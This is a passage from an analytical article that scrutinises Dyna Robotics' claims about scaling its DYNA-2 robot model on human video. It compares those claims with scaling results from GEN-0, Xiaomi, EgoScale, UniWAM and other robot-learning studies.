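The starting error of 0.340 is surprisingly high compared with the main experiment, where the model with only 1,000 hours of video had an error of 0.180 and Dyna's fitted line gives 0.141 at 50,000 hours. A likely reason is that the model with no added video wasn't trained to predict video at all, even on its labelled footage, which would make it one of the action-only models that overfitted. The second row supports this, because adding 1,000 hours to 50,000 increased the footage by only 2%, yet the error fell by 28%. So little new footage could hardly have caused that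 drop, but introducing video prediction for the first time might have.

If so, much of the fall from 0.340 to 0.120 comes from adding any video prediction at all, so the whole fall can't be attributed to more video. The fall from 0.245 to 0.120, still a reduction of about half, is better evidence that more video helps, because every model in those rows predicted video.

Dyna repeated the experiment with 250,000 labelled hours. Adding 750,000 unlabelled hours reduced the error by 16%, from 0.10 to 0.084. If the starting model was again action-only, its error should have been high, since those models got worse as the labelled data grew. Perhaps this time it predicted video on its labelled footage. Neither gmagazine nor the press release explains the difference.

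The second experiment doesn't match the main one either. Its starting model, trained on 250,000 hours, had an error of 0.10, lower than the 0.117 of the main experiment's million-hour model. The experiments may have used different model sizes, training lengths or ways of scaling the movements. Comparisons within each experiment are still informative, but results from the two don't belong on the same curve.

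A company deciding whether to pay for labels would want to know how 750,000 hours of video with labels compare with the same hours without them. The main million-hour run could have provided that comparison if the set-ups had matched. Dyna's results show that unlabelled video can help even when added to a lot of labelled video, but not how much more it would have helped with labels.

### Do the labels matter?

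NVIDIA's DreamZero also benefited from video without action labels. After Ye and colleagues gave it video-only demonstrations by people or another robot, its performance on unseen tasks improved by more than 42% in relative terms.

Action labels still contribute something that video prediction alone may not. *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) tested how easily a small network could infer a robot's movements from the features of various video and image models. Two video models improved a great deal after further training that paired each change in the scene with the movement that caused it. Generic training to predict the next state did not explain the gain. According to the study, however, being able to infer movements from a model's features doesn't guarantee a successful robot.

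The effects of labels and video may depend on each other. *X-World* (2026) compared models with and without two training stages: adapting a general video generator to the robot's setting, and pre-training on actions. All the models then had the same final training, and the table gives their success rates on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks.

| | No action pre-training | Action pre-training |
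|---|---|---|
| No video adaptation | 92.1% | 89.5% |
| Video adaptation | 97.4% | 98.5% |

Action pre-training helped the models that had adapted to video and hurt those that hadn't. Without video adaptation, it lowered performance on the longest tasks from 81.2% to 72.4%. Dyna saw something similar with human data. If one factor helps only when combined with the other, it makes no sense to credit each with a fixed share of the gain.

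### When video prediction helps

*X-World* also provides evidence that video prediction isn't needed throughout training. When its developers removed the video loss from the final stage, the success rate fell only from 98.5% to 98.3%. Scores that high leave little room for improvement, but early video training made a much larger difference on the same test.

The benefit was larger in a test on a real robot. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) compared two versions of a model called FLUX-mimic at sorting soft parts into kits. Both started from the same video generator and trained on the same data. The version that kept predicting video succeeded in all 20 attempts, while the version trained only on actions succeeded in 13. If the two were equally good, a gap that large in either direction would occur less than once in 100 tests. The result is convincing,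 but only for this task.

In *ZERITH V2.5*, Han, Ruby and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when to train on video. They gave every model the same demonstrations and 30,000 training updates. Some models learned video and actions together throughout, while others spent the first 3,000 updates on video alone. The second group scored 17.6 to 19.2 percentage points higher on LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO that varies lighting, camera position and other conditions. Extending joint training to 50,000 updates didn't close the gap.

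Han and colleagues also found which part of the model produced the benefit. ZERITH V2.5, like DYNA-2, has a video network and a separate action network, and the researchers could start either one from the weights produced by the early video training. Using those weights in the video network raised success by 19.7 points over joint training from the start, while using them only in the action network lowered it by 3.9 points. This fits Dyna's design, in which any such benefit has to come through the trunk.

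The choice of noise in flow matching mattered as much as the timing. With the same quantity of video, training only on pure noise gave a success rate 20.8 points lower than training on many different mixtures of video and noise, even though the video network receives pure noise when the robot is working. The training recipe alone can make this much difference, which is a reason to be cautious about comparing different companies' scaling curves by hours of video.

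Video prediction can also use footage that a robot shouldn't imitate. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) trained Fast-WAM on successful and failed attempts to water a plant and fold a pair of glasses. The researchers excluded the failed movements from the action loss but still trained the model to predict the video of those attempts. Compared with training on successful actions alone, the full method reduced video-prediction loss by 33% on one task and 18% on the other, and the robot succeeded more often at both.

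Better video prediction doesn't always lead to better control, however. Han and colleagues caution that low prediction error is by itself a poor measure of how well the action network can use what the video network has learned. A model might predict the pattern on a tablecloth very accurately but the edge of the towel only vaguely.

### How action training can do harm

A network that has learned from video may lose some of that knowledge when it starts learning actions. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that adding action components carelessly can make a video model much worse at generalising. They base this on earlier work by Utkarsh Mishra and colleagues, and their own experiments don't isolate the effect.

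Guo and colleagues train their model, VPP2, to predict manipulation videos before they add an action network. The action network starts out untrained, so its early errors could change the video network in unhelpful ways. To limit this, they freeze the video network's main weights early in action training and adapt it through LoRA, a small set of additional weights.

Complete separation seems to go too far. Success fell when Han and colleagues prevented the action loss from changing the video network throughout joint training. The two groups' results are compatible if the video network should first learn to predict and then be adjusted gently by the action loss.

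Dyna's two losses also adjust the same layers. Neither gmagazine nor the press release describes an initial stage on video alone or any protection of the video network, so adding either may improve DYNA-2 without new footage. Dyna's results do suggest that video prediction counteracts the harm from action training, because the jointly trained models kept improving where the action-only models did not.

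Some of the improvement may also come from what the video network is trained to predict. VPP2 first learns from clips that show a complete action, such as picking up a cup, with a detailed caption. Guo and colleagues compared it with a version that predicted a fixed length of time, which could cut the action short. They gave each version 50 robot scenes with instructions. An automated judge rated 90% of the full model's videos as following the instruction, compared with 42% for the fixed-length version.

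Dyna Robotics' largest reported benefit from video prediction on physical robots was also in following instructions. On tasks in which the robot had to make different movements depending on what a person told it, the company attributes a 133% improvement in scores to video co-training. Its release doesn't give the scores themselves, so this could mean a rise from 30% to 70% or from 3% to 7%. A large effect is plausible, since in DYNA-2 the instruction can reach the action network only through the video network.

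### DYNA-2 against DYNA-1

Dyna compared an early version of DYNA-2 with DYNA-1, its vision-language-action model, using the same pre-training data, post-training data and hyperparameters (settings such as how strongly each update changes the network). It tested three checkpoints of each model (copies saved at different points in pre-training) on seven tasks. Because both models had the same data, the comparison tests the effect of changing the model, not the effect of adding more hours of data.

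That change includes both a video backbone in place of Qwen3-VL-4B and an additional training objective. If the backbone came from a pre-trained video generator, some of DYNA-2's advantage may come from footage that neither model saw in Dyna's own training. Predicting video also takes a lot of extra computation, so the two models may not have used the same amount over the same number of training steps.

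Dyna calls the result a lower bound on DYNA-2's advantage because it had tuned its training process for DYNA-1. This is reasonable as far as tuning goes, since settings chosen for DYNA-2 would probably have improved its results. But "lower bound" is too strong because the starting networks and computation could have favoured DYNA-2.

gmagazine reports that DYNA-2's success rate across all seven tasks was 1.55 times DYNA-1's. In its release, Dyna calls the same figure a "customer-quality pass rate" and says both models completed 99.9% of tasks. If both figures come from the same test, Dyna's label must be the right one, because a model can't succeed 1.55 times as often as one that already succeeds 99.9% of the time. In that case, both robots nearly always finished the job, but DYNA-2 more often finished it well enough for a customer.

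DYNA-2 met the quality standard 1.55 times as often as DYNA-1, so DYNA-1 can have met it at most 65% of the time, since a higher rate would put DYNA-2 above 100%. DYNA-2's average grade was only 1.12 times DYNA-1's, but a pass mark can turn a modest difference in quality into a large difference in pass rates. For example, if grades out of 100 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17 and the pass mark is 80, raising the average from 75 to 84 (a factor of 1.12) raises the pass rate from 38% to 59% (a factor of about 1.55).

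When Dyna compared the models on the same task at the same point in training, DYNA-2 won 65% of the time, DYNA-1 won 29%, and the rest were ties. Seven tasks and three checkpoints should give 21 comparisons, but the percentages don't match any split of 21. The smallest total they match is 17, with 11 wins for DYNA-2, 5 losses and a tie. If there were 17 comparisons, a model no better than DYNA-1 would win at least 11 of the 16 that weren't ties about one time in ten by chance. Dyna may have counted individual attempts, in which case the evidence could be much stronger.

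World-action models don't always beat VLAs in other groups' tests. Guo and colleagues tested VPP2, the VLA π0.5 and Fast-WAM on ten kinds of task with a two-armed ALOHA robot. All three had trained on data from this kind of robot, but not on the specific tasks. VPP2 succeeded 58.5% of the time, π0.5 40.0% and Fast-WAM 20.5%. Fast-WAM is the most similar to DYNA-2 because it controls the robot without generating future video. VPP2's action network uses a quick prediction of the video, but the model also had more detailed captions and may have seen more video, so the source of its lead isn't clear.

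In simulation, the difference between familiar and unfamiliar tasks was even larger. Fast-WAM and π0.5 both succeeded about 97% of the time on the standard LIBERO tasks. When the test combined familiar objects, positions and goals in new ways, Fast-WAM fell to 9.4% and π0.5 to 26.8%, while VPP2 reached 63.9%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that π0.5 also beat Fast-WAM at folding real towels. Training with video prediction therefore does not guarantee an advantage over a good VLA, and Dyna's result is better evidence about DYNA-2 and DYNA-1 than about the two kinds of model in general.

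### At customers' sites

DYNA-2 outperformed DYNA-1 most at sites that were new to both models. In Dyna's own building, both met the company's production standard nearly 100% of the time. At new customer sites, DYNA-2 met it 87% of the time and DYNA-1 46%, so DYNA-2 failed about a quarter as often (13% against 54%). The robots had already had post-training, so only the sites were new.

Operators at the sites, who had no part in developing the models, graded the work. That is better than having the developers grade it, particularly when a pass depends on whether a towel looks neat. But *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that Dyna chose the evaluators for its comparison with DYNA-1, and the operators may have known which model they were grading.

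The number of sites matters more than the number of attempts. A robot could fold thousands of towels in one laundry and still reveal little about how it would do in another with darker rooms or larger tables. gmagazine refers to "customer sites", but the press release describes "a zero-shot customer deployment", which sounds like a single site.

Other changes could have contributed too. In the Silicon Valley 101 interview that TMTPost published, Jason Ma said that deployment depends on the whole system, including whether engineers can see what the model, the robot and its onboard computer did during the day. If Dyna tested DYNA-1 first and improved the cameras or the monitoring before testing DYNA-2, the 41-point gap would include their benefit.

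The result is consistent with DreamZero's clear lead over VLAs in new places. A model that has learned how cloth moves may depend less on data from the particular laundry where it works.

The press release reports the customer result under "matched training steps and datasets", so it is evidence for DYNA-2's design rather than for the million hours of human video. To find out whether more human video helps at a new site, Dyna could test all four versions from its main experiment at the same laundry. If the 100,000-hour version passed as often as the million-hour one, customers would have gained little from the other 900,000 hours.

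## Compare with scaling results from robot data

When Dyna announced DYNA-2 in August 2026, researchers had been measuring how robots improve with more data for about two years. Several of the best-known results use data from hand-held grippers. This data falls between teleoperation data and video of bare hands. A person does the task without a robot, holding a robot-style gripper and squeezing it to pick things up. A camera films the work, and software calculates the gripper's path. The most common design is the Universal Manipulation Interface, or UMI.

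### New places or more repetition

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used UMI grippers to record more than 40,000 demonstrations. Their two main tasks were pouring from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its pad. In one experiment, they recorded each task in 32 places, with different objects in each, and trained models on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these place-and-object combinations. They then tested the models on a robot in eight new places with new objects.

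Testers gave each step of a task up to three points. The gap to a perfect score shrank roughly as a power law as the researchers collected demonstrations in more places, with more objects, or both. More demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 16 places and 64 objects, scores levelled off at about 800 demonstrations, although the researchers had more than 6,400. They concluded that 50 demonstrations per combination of place and object were enough for tasks of this difficulty. To test this, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of two new tasks. In unfamiliar places, the resulting models succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding a towel and 90% of the time at unplugging a charger.

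This agrees with the evidence from *Open-HumanWAM* that variety matters as well as hours. But the limit of 50 demonstrations may not apply to DYNA-2, because each of Lin's models learned a single task and DYNA-2 learns many. More footage from the same kitchen could still help if people do different things there.

Lin and colleagues nested their datasets, as Dyna did, and took more precautions in testing. They randomly chose which model would control the robot before each attempt and used the same starting positions for every model. However, they trained models with more data for longer, up to about 500,000 steps compared with 53,000 for the smallest dataset, so their curves combine the effects of data and computation.

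The researchers had six points per curve, compared with Dyna's four, and considered six too few to justify adding a floor to the formula. They predicted that the mouse task would need 1,191 combinations of place and object to reach a score of 0.99, but left the test to others. They also found that action error on held-out recordings often didn't track performance on the robot.

### What the older studies add up to

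Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for scaling results in 327 papers and found some in only 13% of them. They fitted a separate curve to each set of results, using

error rate = (A/D)^α + E

where the error rate is the percentage of failed attempts, D is the amount of data and E is a constant. A and α set the height and slope of the curve. Across 131 data curves, the average slope was −0.276 in the notation used for Dyna's laws. It was steeper for tasks in the training data (−0.389) than for unfamiliar ones (−0.155). Ignoring the constant, ten times as much data would remove 59% of failures on familiar tasks but only 30% on unfamiliar ones.

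These averages are less reliable than the number of papers suggests. The typical experiment varied the data by a factor of only ten, and Sartor and Thompson accepted curves with as few as three points. Their formula has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually pass exactly through three points whether or not the relation is a power law. They also kept only slopes between 0 and −1, which excludes every curve that got worse with more data and some that improved very quickly.

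In 18 of the survey's 275 data-scaling experiments, a model that never succeeded with the smallest amount of data began to succeed with more. Dyna's jump from zero on the lockbox key task is therefore unusual but not new. Sartor and Thompson suspect that researchers underreport tasks that their models fail.

Later projects used far more data, but *Physical AI* concluded in October 2026 that robot-learning research still had not established universal scaling exponents or a dependable link between loss and success on a robot.

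### GEN-0

In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a robot control model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of object handling in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. The company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Developers of other leading models had much less data. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives about 10,000 hours of robot data for the model π0 and 20,000 for LingBot-VLA. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) introduced LingBot-VLA 2.0 in July 2026, with 50,000 hours of robot data and 10,000 hours of human video.

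Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes the scaling test. The company pre-trained models on different subsets of its data, then post-trained each on 16 groups of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. More pre-training data lowered the error in predicting the next action on all 16. Generalist AI describes the trend as

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

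where L is the error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each group of tasks. This is the same as y = a·D^b, with b = −α and no floor. For handling clothes, the company extended the curve to a billion sequences, but it did not report training a model to check the forecast.

Generalist AI measured error after post-training, whereas Dyna measured it before its models had seen any robot data. Dyna's test is a stricter check of whether knowledge transfers from people to robots. Generalist AI's test is closer to what a buyer needs to know, because a robot will have been post-trained before it is put to work.

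Generalist AI found the same trend in blind comparisons on physical robots. After training on 5.6 hours of task data, models with more pre-training data succeeded more often. Even with pre-training on a very large dataset, the best results, up to 99%, needed more than 550 hours of task data.

Generalist AI's GEN-0 models with about one billion parameters stopped improving as training continued, which the company calls ossification, while models with six and seven billion kept improving. If Dyna used one model size throughout and it was too small, the weak gains between 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours could reflect the limits of the model rather than of human video. Repeating the two largest runs with a bigger model would test this. Generalist AI tested no sizes between one and six billion parameters, so the size needed to avoid ossification could be anywhere in that range, and it may differ for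 other kinds of model.

The GEN-0 results also show a risk in relying on action error alone. Generalist AI compared eight pre-training datasets, one of which combined two types of recording from the same supplier. The combined dataset gave a higher action error than either type alone, and the highest of the eight on two of the three groups of tasks tested. But it ranked first or second on reverse KL divergence. A model scores well on this measure if it commits to one plausible movement instead of averaging several, like the model that picks a side of the cup. A company choosing data by action error alone would have rejected a dataset that did very well on reverse KL divergence.

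### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

Generalist AI followed GEN-0 with GEN-1 in April 2026 and GEN-1.5 in August. GEN-1 was trained on more than half a million hours of data. Generalist AI reports that GEN-1 averaged a 99% success rate on servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a GEN-0 model without pre-training. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task.

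The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training helps. The rise to 99% is weaker evidence for the effect of data, because GEN-1 also used more computation, better algorithms and reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts.

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that the model's error on held-out recordings was still falling after more than eight months of pre-training. The company changed the architecture and algorithms during that time, so this isn't a scaling law for data either. GEN-1.5 could copy a simple task after one demonstration lasting a few seconds, and its success rate averaged 59% across ten tasks. Ten small updates using five minutes of data per task raised this to 83%.

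### Are hand-held grippers human data?

Whether Dyna was "first" depends on how you classify recordings like these. In 2025 Generalist AI said its dataset came from "robot data operations" and a network of "data collection devices and robots". In the GEN-1 announcement, it wrote that the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 had trained "without any robot data", using low-cost devices worn by people. Both descriptions can be true if the robots supplied only post-training data. By August 2026 the company was calling recordings made with hand-held grippers "human data". Xiaomi, which also trains on such recordings, calls them "embodiment-free".

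Recordings made with handheld grippers are best treated as a category between human and robot data. A person makes the movements, at human speed and with a sense of touch, but uses a tool shaped like a robot's hand. The model doesn't have to map five fingers onto a gripper, and the device tracks its own path, so software doesn't have to estimate where hidden fingers are. DYNA-2 had neither advantage, so its transfer from people to robots is more surprising.

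If gripper recordings count as human data, Dyna wasn't first. Generalist AI had reported a power law from such recordings nine months before Dyna, and Lin and colleagues had reported one almost two years before Dyna, using no robot data in training. Lin and colleagues' result also undercuts Generalist AI's statement that GEN-0 showed "for the first time" that scaling laws exist in robotics. If only video of bare hands counts, neither result is a precedent, and the relevant rival is NVIDIA's *EgoScale*.

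Dyna Robotics also claims that DYNA-2 is the first robot foundation model trained on more than a million hours of data. This claim is more plausible, since GEN-1 was trained on about half as much four months earlier.

### Xiaomi's shorter, steeper curve

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that the electronics company Xiaomi pre-trained on more than 100,000 hours of UMI recordings. Because computing power was limited, Xiaomi used only about 20,000 hours for its scaling test, comparing models trained on 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of that subset.

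Action error on held-out recordings fell with each increase in data. The models trained on about 2,500 and 5,000 hours began to overfit, and Xiaomi stopped their training early. The models Dyna trained on its smallest datasets could have overfit too.

Xiaomi then gave every model the same post-training and tested them on four tasks: storing shoes, packing a bag, tidying a table, and tidying a sofa. The models were already familiar with these tasks, but the tests used new homes and objects.

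| Hours of gripper data in pre-training | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 74% |
| 2,500 | 53% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 31% |
| 20,000 | 75% | 25% |

A power law through the failure rates at 2,500 and 10,000 hours predicts a 25% failure rate at 20,000 hours, as Xiaomi measured. This is a modest test because the forecast covers only one doubling, and a few lucky attempts could have produced the match. But Dyna's action errors showed no such agreement. The slope is about −0.30, so the failure rate would halve with every tenfold increase in data.

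These results came from post-training on robot recordings as well as from the gripper recordings. Xiaomi's full post-training set contains about 10,000 hours, including more than 7,200 from its own robots, but Xiaomi used only a subset of the robot recordings for this test. Dyna's post-training used at most ten hours of data per task.

Action error in pre-training understated the value of a larger model. Model size affected it less than data did, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck. On robots, however, increasing the model from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised the success rate by 14 points, from 61% to 75%, and increasing it again to 10.5 billion added 4 more. Doubling the data from 10,000 to 20,000 hours added only 6 points.

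According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, Xiaomi has released the model's weights, code and scripts for the simulated tests. These don't reproduce the scaling curve, but they let outsiders check Xiaomi's work much more closely than Dyna's.

### Data from robots themselves

*UniWAM* (2026) uses the more traditional kind of robot data. It trained a world-action model on 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 hours of robot recordings, with and without an equal amount of egocentric human video. It found a "remarkably clean" log-linear relation between validation loss and total hours, and robots succeeded more often as the loss fell. The human video helped only once the dataset reached 1,000 hours, and it helped more as the dataset grew. Dyna's results also improved much faster beyond a certain amount of data, but the resemblance is only suggestive because *UniWAM* increased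 the robot data at the same time.

*1X World Model* (2025), from the humanoid maker 1X, studies a model that simulates a robot's actions rather than controlling them. Given a planned series of movements, the model generates a video of what would happen and predicts whether the attempt would succeed. Engineers can use it to compare versions of a control model without running each one on a robot for days.

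1X started with a model trained on web video, then trained it further on between 10% and 100% of its recordings for a task. Each larger dataset included the smaller ones, and all had equal numbers of successes and failures. With more data, the model became more accurate at predicting success on two tasks, but 1X did not fit a power law. Data from one task also helped with another. Adding a much larger set of recordings from a different pick-and-drop task raised accuracy on moving objects between shelves from 63% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

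The source of the data mattered a great deal. 1X compared teleoperation, robots' unguided play, human video and recordings of robots working on their own, and found the recordings of autonomous work most useful. Failures were especially valuable. Without them, the model predicted success too often, and in its videos objects shifted into positions that were easier to grasp. Asking operators to fail on purpose didn't solve the problem, because their mistakes were too obvious.

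A million hours of video of competent people at work may not fill this gap. Cooks occasionally drop things, but not the way a two-finger gripper does. The gap may matter less for DYNA-2 than for 1X's model, since DYNA-2 has to choose good movements, not predict the results of bad ones. But a robot also has to recover from its own mistakes, and it probably needs examples of them.

### The studies side by side

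| Study | What varied | Range | Measure | Points on the curve | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Places and objects | 1–32 | Robot score | 6 | The researchers, blinded |
| Generalist AI (GEN-0) | Pre-training data, mostly from devices on people | Subsets of 270,000 hours | Action error after post-training; robot success | Several | The company, with blind robot tests |
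| 1X | Robot recordings of one task | 10–100% of the set | Accuracy in predicting success | Several | The company |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Hand-held gripper data | 2,500–20,000 hours | Action error; robot success | 4 | The company |
| *UniWAM* | Robot data, with or without human video | 250–5,000 hours | Validation loss; robot success | 5 | The developers |
| Dyna Robotics (DYNA-2) | Egocentric human video | 1,000–1,000,000 hours | Action error; robot score | 4 | The company |

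DYNA-2 covers the widest range of data, a thousandfold increase compared with 32-fold for Lin and colleagues, 20-fold for *UniWAM* and 8-fold for Xiaomi. It has no more points than Xiaomi, so its points are much further apart. In every case, the people who built the models also tested them.

### Why the exponents don't compare

Ranking these results by how steep their curves are would be misleading, because the exponent depends heavily on the choice of measure. If a robot's typical miss shrinks as D^(−0.1), its squared error shrinks as D^(−0.2), so the exponent doubles even though the robot's performance is the same.

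A floor can change the exponent even more. Dyna's four error values on human video fit an exponent of −0.0184 without a floor about as well as they fit −0.3 with one. Sartor and Thompson's formula includes a constant that can act as a floor, but Generalist AI's doesn't. Even a formula with a floor may have the wrong shape. Zholus and colleagues fitted several formulas to the errors of their smaller models and used them to predict the errors of larger ones. Predictions from the ordinary power law with a floor were off by two to three times as much as those from the version whose slope could change.

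The exponent also depends on what the horizontal axis measures. If a robot's shortfall shrinks as the number of places to the power −0.6, but the number of places grows only as the square root of the hours, the same improvement plotted against hours has an exponent of −0.3. Sartor and Thompson report that Lin's exponents ranged from −0.446 to −0.844, much steeper than their own average. This may be partly because Lin counted places and objects, while most of the other studies counted demonstrations.

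Harder tasks can also need far more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026), which tested peg insertion, stacking and ball rolling, found that failure rates fell as a power of the number of demonstrations, N. For a given success rate, log N rose linearly with 1/(P − c), where P is the precision setting and c is a constant for each task. The number of demonstrations needed therefore rises steeply as P approaches c. If the 1/(P − c) term multiplies N by 10 at one setting, it multiplies N by 100 when the gap between P and c is half as large. The slope for an average over many tasks, like Dyna's, therefore depends on how many of them require precision.

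It is somewhat fairer to compare how far each robot fell short of 100%. On Dyna's 14 tasks, the average shortfall fell from 80% to 47% over the whole range, or by about a sixth with each tenfold increase in video. Xiaomi's failure rate was falling by half with each tenfold increase in gripper data. This suggests that an hour of gripper data may help considerably more than an hour of video, but the comparison can't establish how much more because the tasks, scoring, model types and amounts of post-training all differed.

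### What an hour contains and costs

| One hour of | Requires | Record of movement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator | Exact, from the robot's joints | Slow, often clumsy movements |
| Hand-held gripper data | A person and a special gripper | The gripper's path and opening | No fingers or robot arm |
| Egocentric video | A person and a camera | Hand positions estimated by software | Imprecise movements, no forces |
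| A robot's own attempts | A robot and someone to supervise it | Exact, including failures | Limited to what the robot can already try |

Robots aren't always the main expense in teleoperation. The two-arm station that Allshire and colleagues used costs about $8,000. If it runs for 2,000 hours a year and lasts only one year, the hardware adds $4 to each hour, probably much less than the operator's wage. Collecting a million hours in a year would take 500 such stations, costing $4 million in total, and 500 full-time operators who produce only data. Humanoids would cost more. The unusable recordings that Potter mentions also raise the price per useful hour.

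An hour of teleoperation also contains less work, because operators move slowly when they have no sense of touch, delayed controls and a poor view. If folding a shirt takes three times as long by remote control, an hour of recording contains a third as many folded shirts. Developers may then train on the same recordings repeatedly. *Mind to Hand* (2025) studied how repetition affects loss and found that a scaling law designed for limited data closely predicted the results.

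Hand-held grippers avoid most of these problems but restrict what people can record. About 90% of Lin and colleagues' demonstrations were usable. Dark rooms and blank walls disrupted the tracking software, and large moving objects such as doors and drawers could block the camera, so the researchers avoided tasks like opening drawers. Grippers also get in the way of normal work. A cook can wear a head camera for a whole shift, but preparing every meal with two-finger grippers would be impractical.

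That makes bare-hand video easier to collect in bulk. Maxinsights, the supplier named in coverage of DYNA-2, can film about 100,000 hours a week, roughly ten times the rate Generalist AI reported in November 2025.

After collection, video also needs hand tracking, and both kinds of recording may need written descriptions. Software has made these descriptions fairly quick to produce. For example, Xiaomi captioned more than 100,000 hours in about two weeks.

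Human video can therefore be better value even if an hour of it improves a robot less than an hour of gripper data does. If video costs a tenth as much per hour, it is worth buying instead whenever ten hours of it improve a robot more than one hour of gripper data. A developer could test this by spending the same amount on each kind of data, training the same model on each and comparing the results on a robot. Dyna's curve alone doesn't provide this comparison, because every point on it uses the same kind of data.

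## Compare with other scaling results from human video

If gripper recordings don't count as human data, Dyna's claim to be first depends on earlier work with video of people's bare hands. NVIDIA published a scaling law from such video in February 2026, six months before DYNA-2, and its robots improved as the hours of video increased.

### What EgoScale had already shown

*EgoScale* trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of egocentric video covering 6,015 tasks in 9,869 scenes. Software estimated the camera's motion and the position of 21 points on each hand. NVIDIA's team then converted the finger positions into joint angles for the Sharpa hand, a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. These labels describe the fingers in much more detail than Dyna's wrist poses and grasp signals do.

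When the team left out that detail and pre-trained a model on wrist movements alone, the model did badly on every task, often gripping tools too weakly or closing the hand too early. Dyna also tested robots with five-fingered hands, so more detailed finger labels might have improved its results with those robots.

For the scaling test, the team pre-trained models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours and measured each one's action error on 2,000 held-out recordings of people. The results fit the formula

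L = 0.024 − 0.003·ln D

where L is the error and D the amount of video. This is a log-linear law. Each tenfold increase in video subtracts the same amount from the error, here about 0.007, whereas under a power law it would remove the same percentage. The R² is 0.9983, a much closer fit than any of Dyna's.

The paper defines D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to 0.015 at 20,000, a drop of more than a third. Even with that unit, the line would reach zero at around three million hours, so it has to flatten before that point.

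Dyna's error on human video fell by only 12% over a much wider range. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. NVIDIA's team had each model make 16 predictions at every moment and compared their average with the recording. In the earlier example of the cup, a model that picks a side at random has an average squared error of 2. The average of 16 such picks is usually close to 0, which gives an error of about 1.06. More video can't remove the error caused by the model's own randomness, but averaging removes most of it. If Dyna scored single predictions, its curve would look flatter for this reason alone.

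The team also post-trained the five models for a robot with Sharpa hands. The tasks were rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. The shirt task had 20 robot demonstrations and the others 100 each. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

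NVIDIA's team concluded that error on human video strongly predicts how well a robot will perform. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the five models differed only in how much video they were trained on, and any two measures that improve with more video will correlate. A better test would keep the video the same, vary something else, such as model size, and check whether the model with the lower error still controlled the robot better.

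### Mid-training

*EgoScale*'s full training recipe includes a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training. This stage uses about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings covering 344 tabletop tasks. People and robots did similar tasks in front of identically placed cameras, and the people wore gloves that tracked their fingers.

With this stage, the model could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. It folded shirts 88% of the time. It unscrewed water bottles 55% of the time, given one robot demonstration and 100 human ones for each of three bottles. Models without either the human pre-training or the mid-training failed. The recipe also worked on a Unitree G1, a humanoid with three-fingered hands, where human pre-training raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks.

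DYNA-2 removed a bottle cap in half its attempts after about ten minutes of robot data. *EgoScale* reached a similar success rate with about 1/48 as much video. The hands, bottles and demonstrations differed, so we can't tell which model was better, but the results suggest that a few hours of carefully matched recordings can make up for a lot of unmatched footage.

*EgoScale* left mid-training out of its scaling test. Its five models went straight from human video to post-training on the robot tasks, as Dyna's four did. *EgoScale*'s scaling law is therefore still a precedent for Dyna's, and pre-training on human data alone was not new.

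### What DYNA-2 added

Dyna increased the amount of video a thousandfold, compared with twentyfold in *EgoScale*, and its largest collection was about 48 times as big as the largest in *EgoScale*. Dyna also tested a world-action model instead of a vision-language-action model.

The most original part of Dyna's work is that it tested its model on robot recordings before any robot training. NVIDIA's formula describes errors in predicting human actions, and NVIDIA measured robot performance after post-training.

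Dyna's strongest claim to novelty is its curve for errors on robot recordings, but that curve is its least regular and contains the bend between 10,000 and 100,000 hours. The errors on human video lie fairly close to a smooth line, but *EgoScale* had already reported a tighter fit for that kind of test.

### Human video against robot data

Another precedent is *HumanScale* (June 2026), in which Ma, Bi and colleagues compared human video with teleoperation data for pre-training. They trained the same kind of world-action model on up to 5,000 hours of one or the other, then post-trained every version on 15 robot tasks with 100 demonstrations per task. They tested the models on new recordings of those tasks and on recordings of 25 other tasks.

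| Pre-training | Loss on the 15 tasks | Loss on the 25 other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

On familiar tasks, the two sources were about equally useful. On unfamiliar tasks, human video gave about 20% lower loss, and more robot data did not consistently improve results. Both human-video curves fit a log-linear law, with R² values of 0.86 and 0.94.

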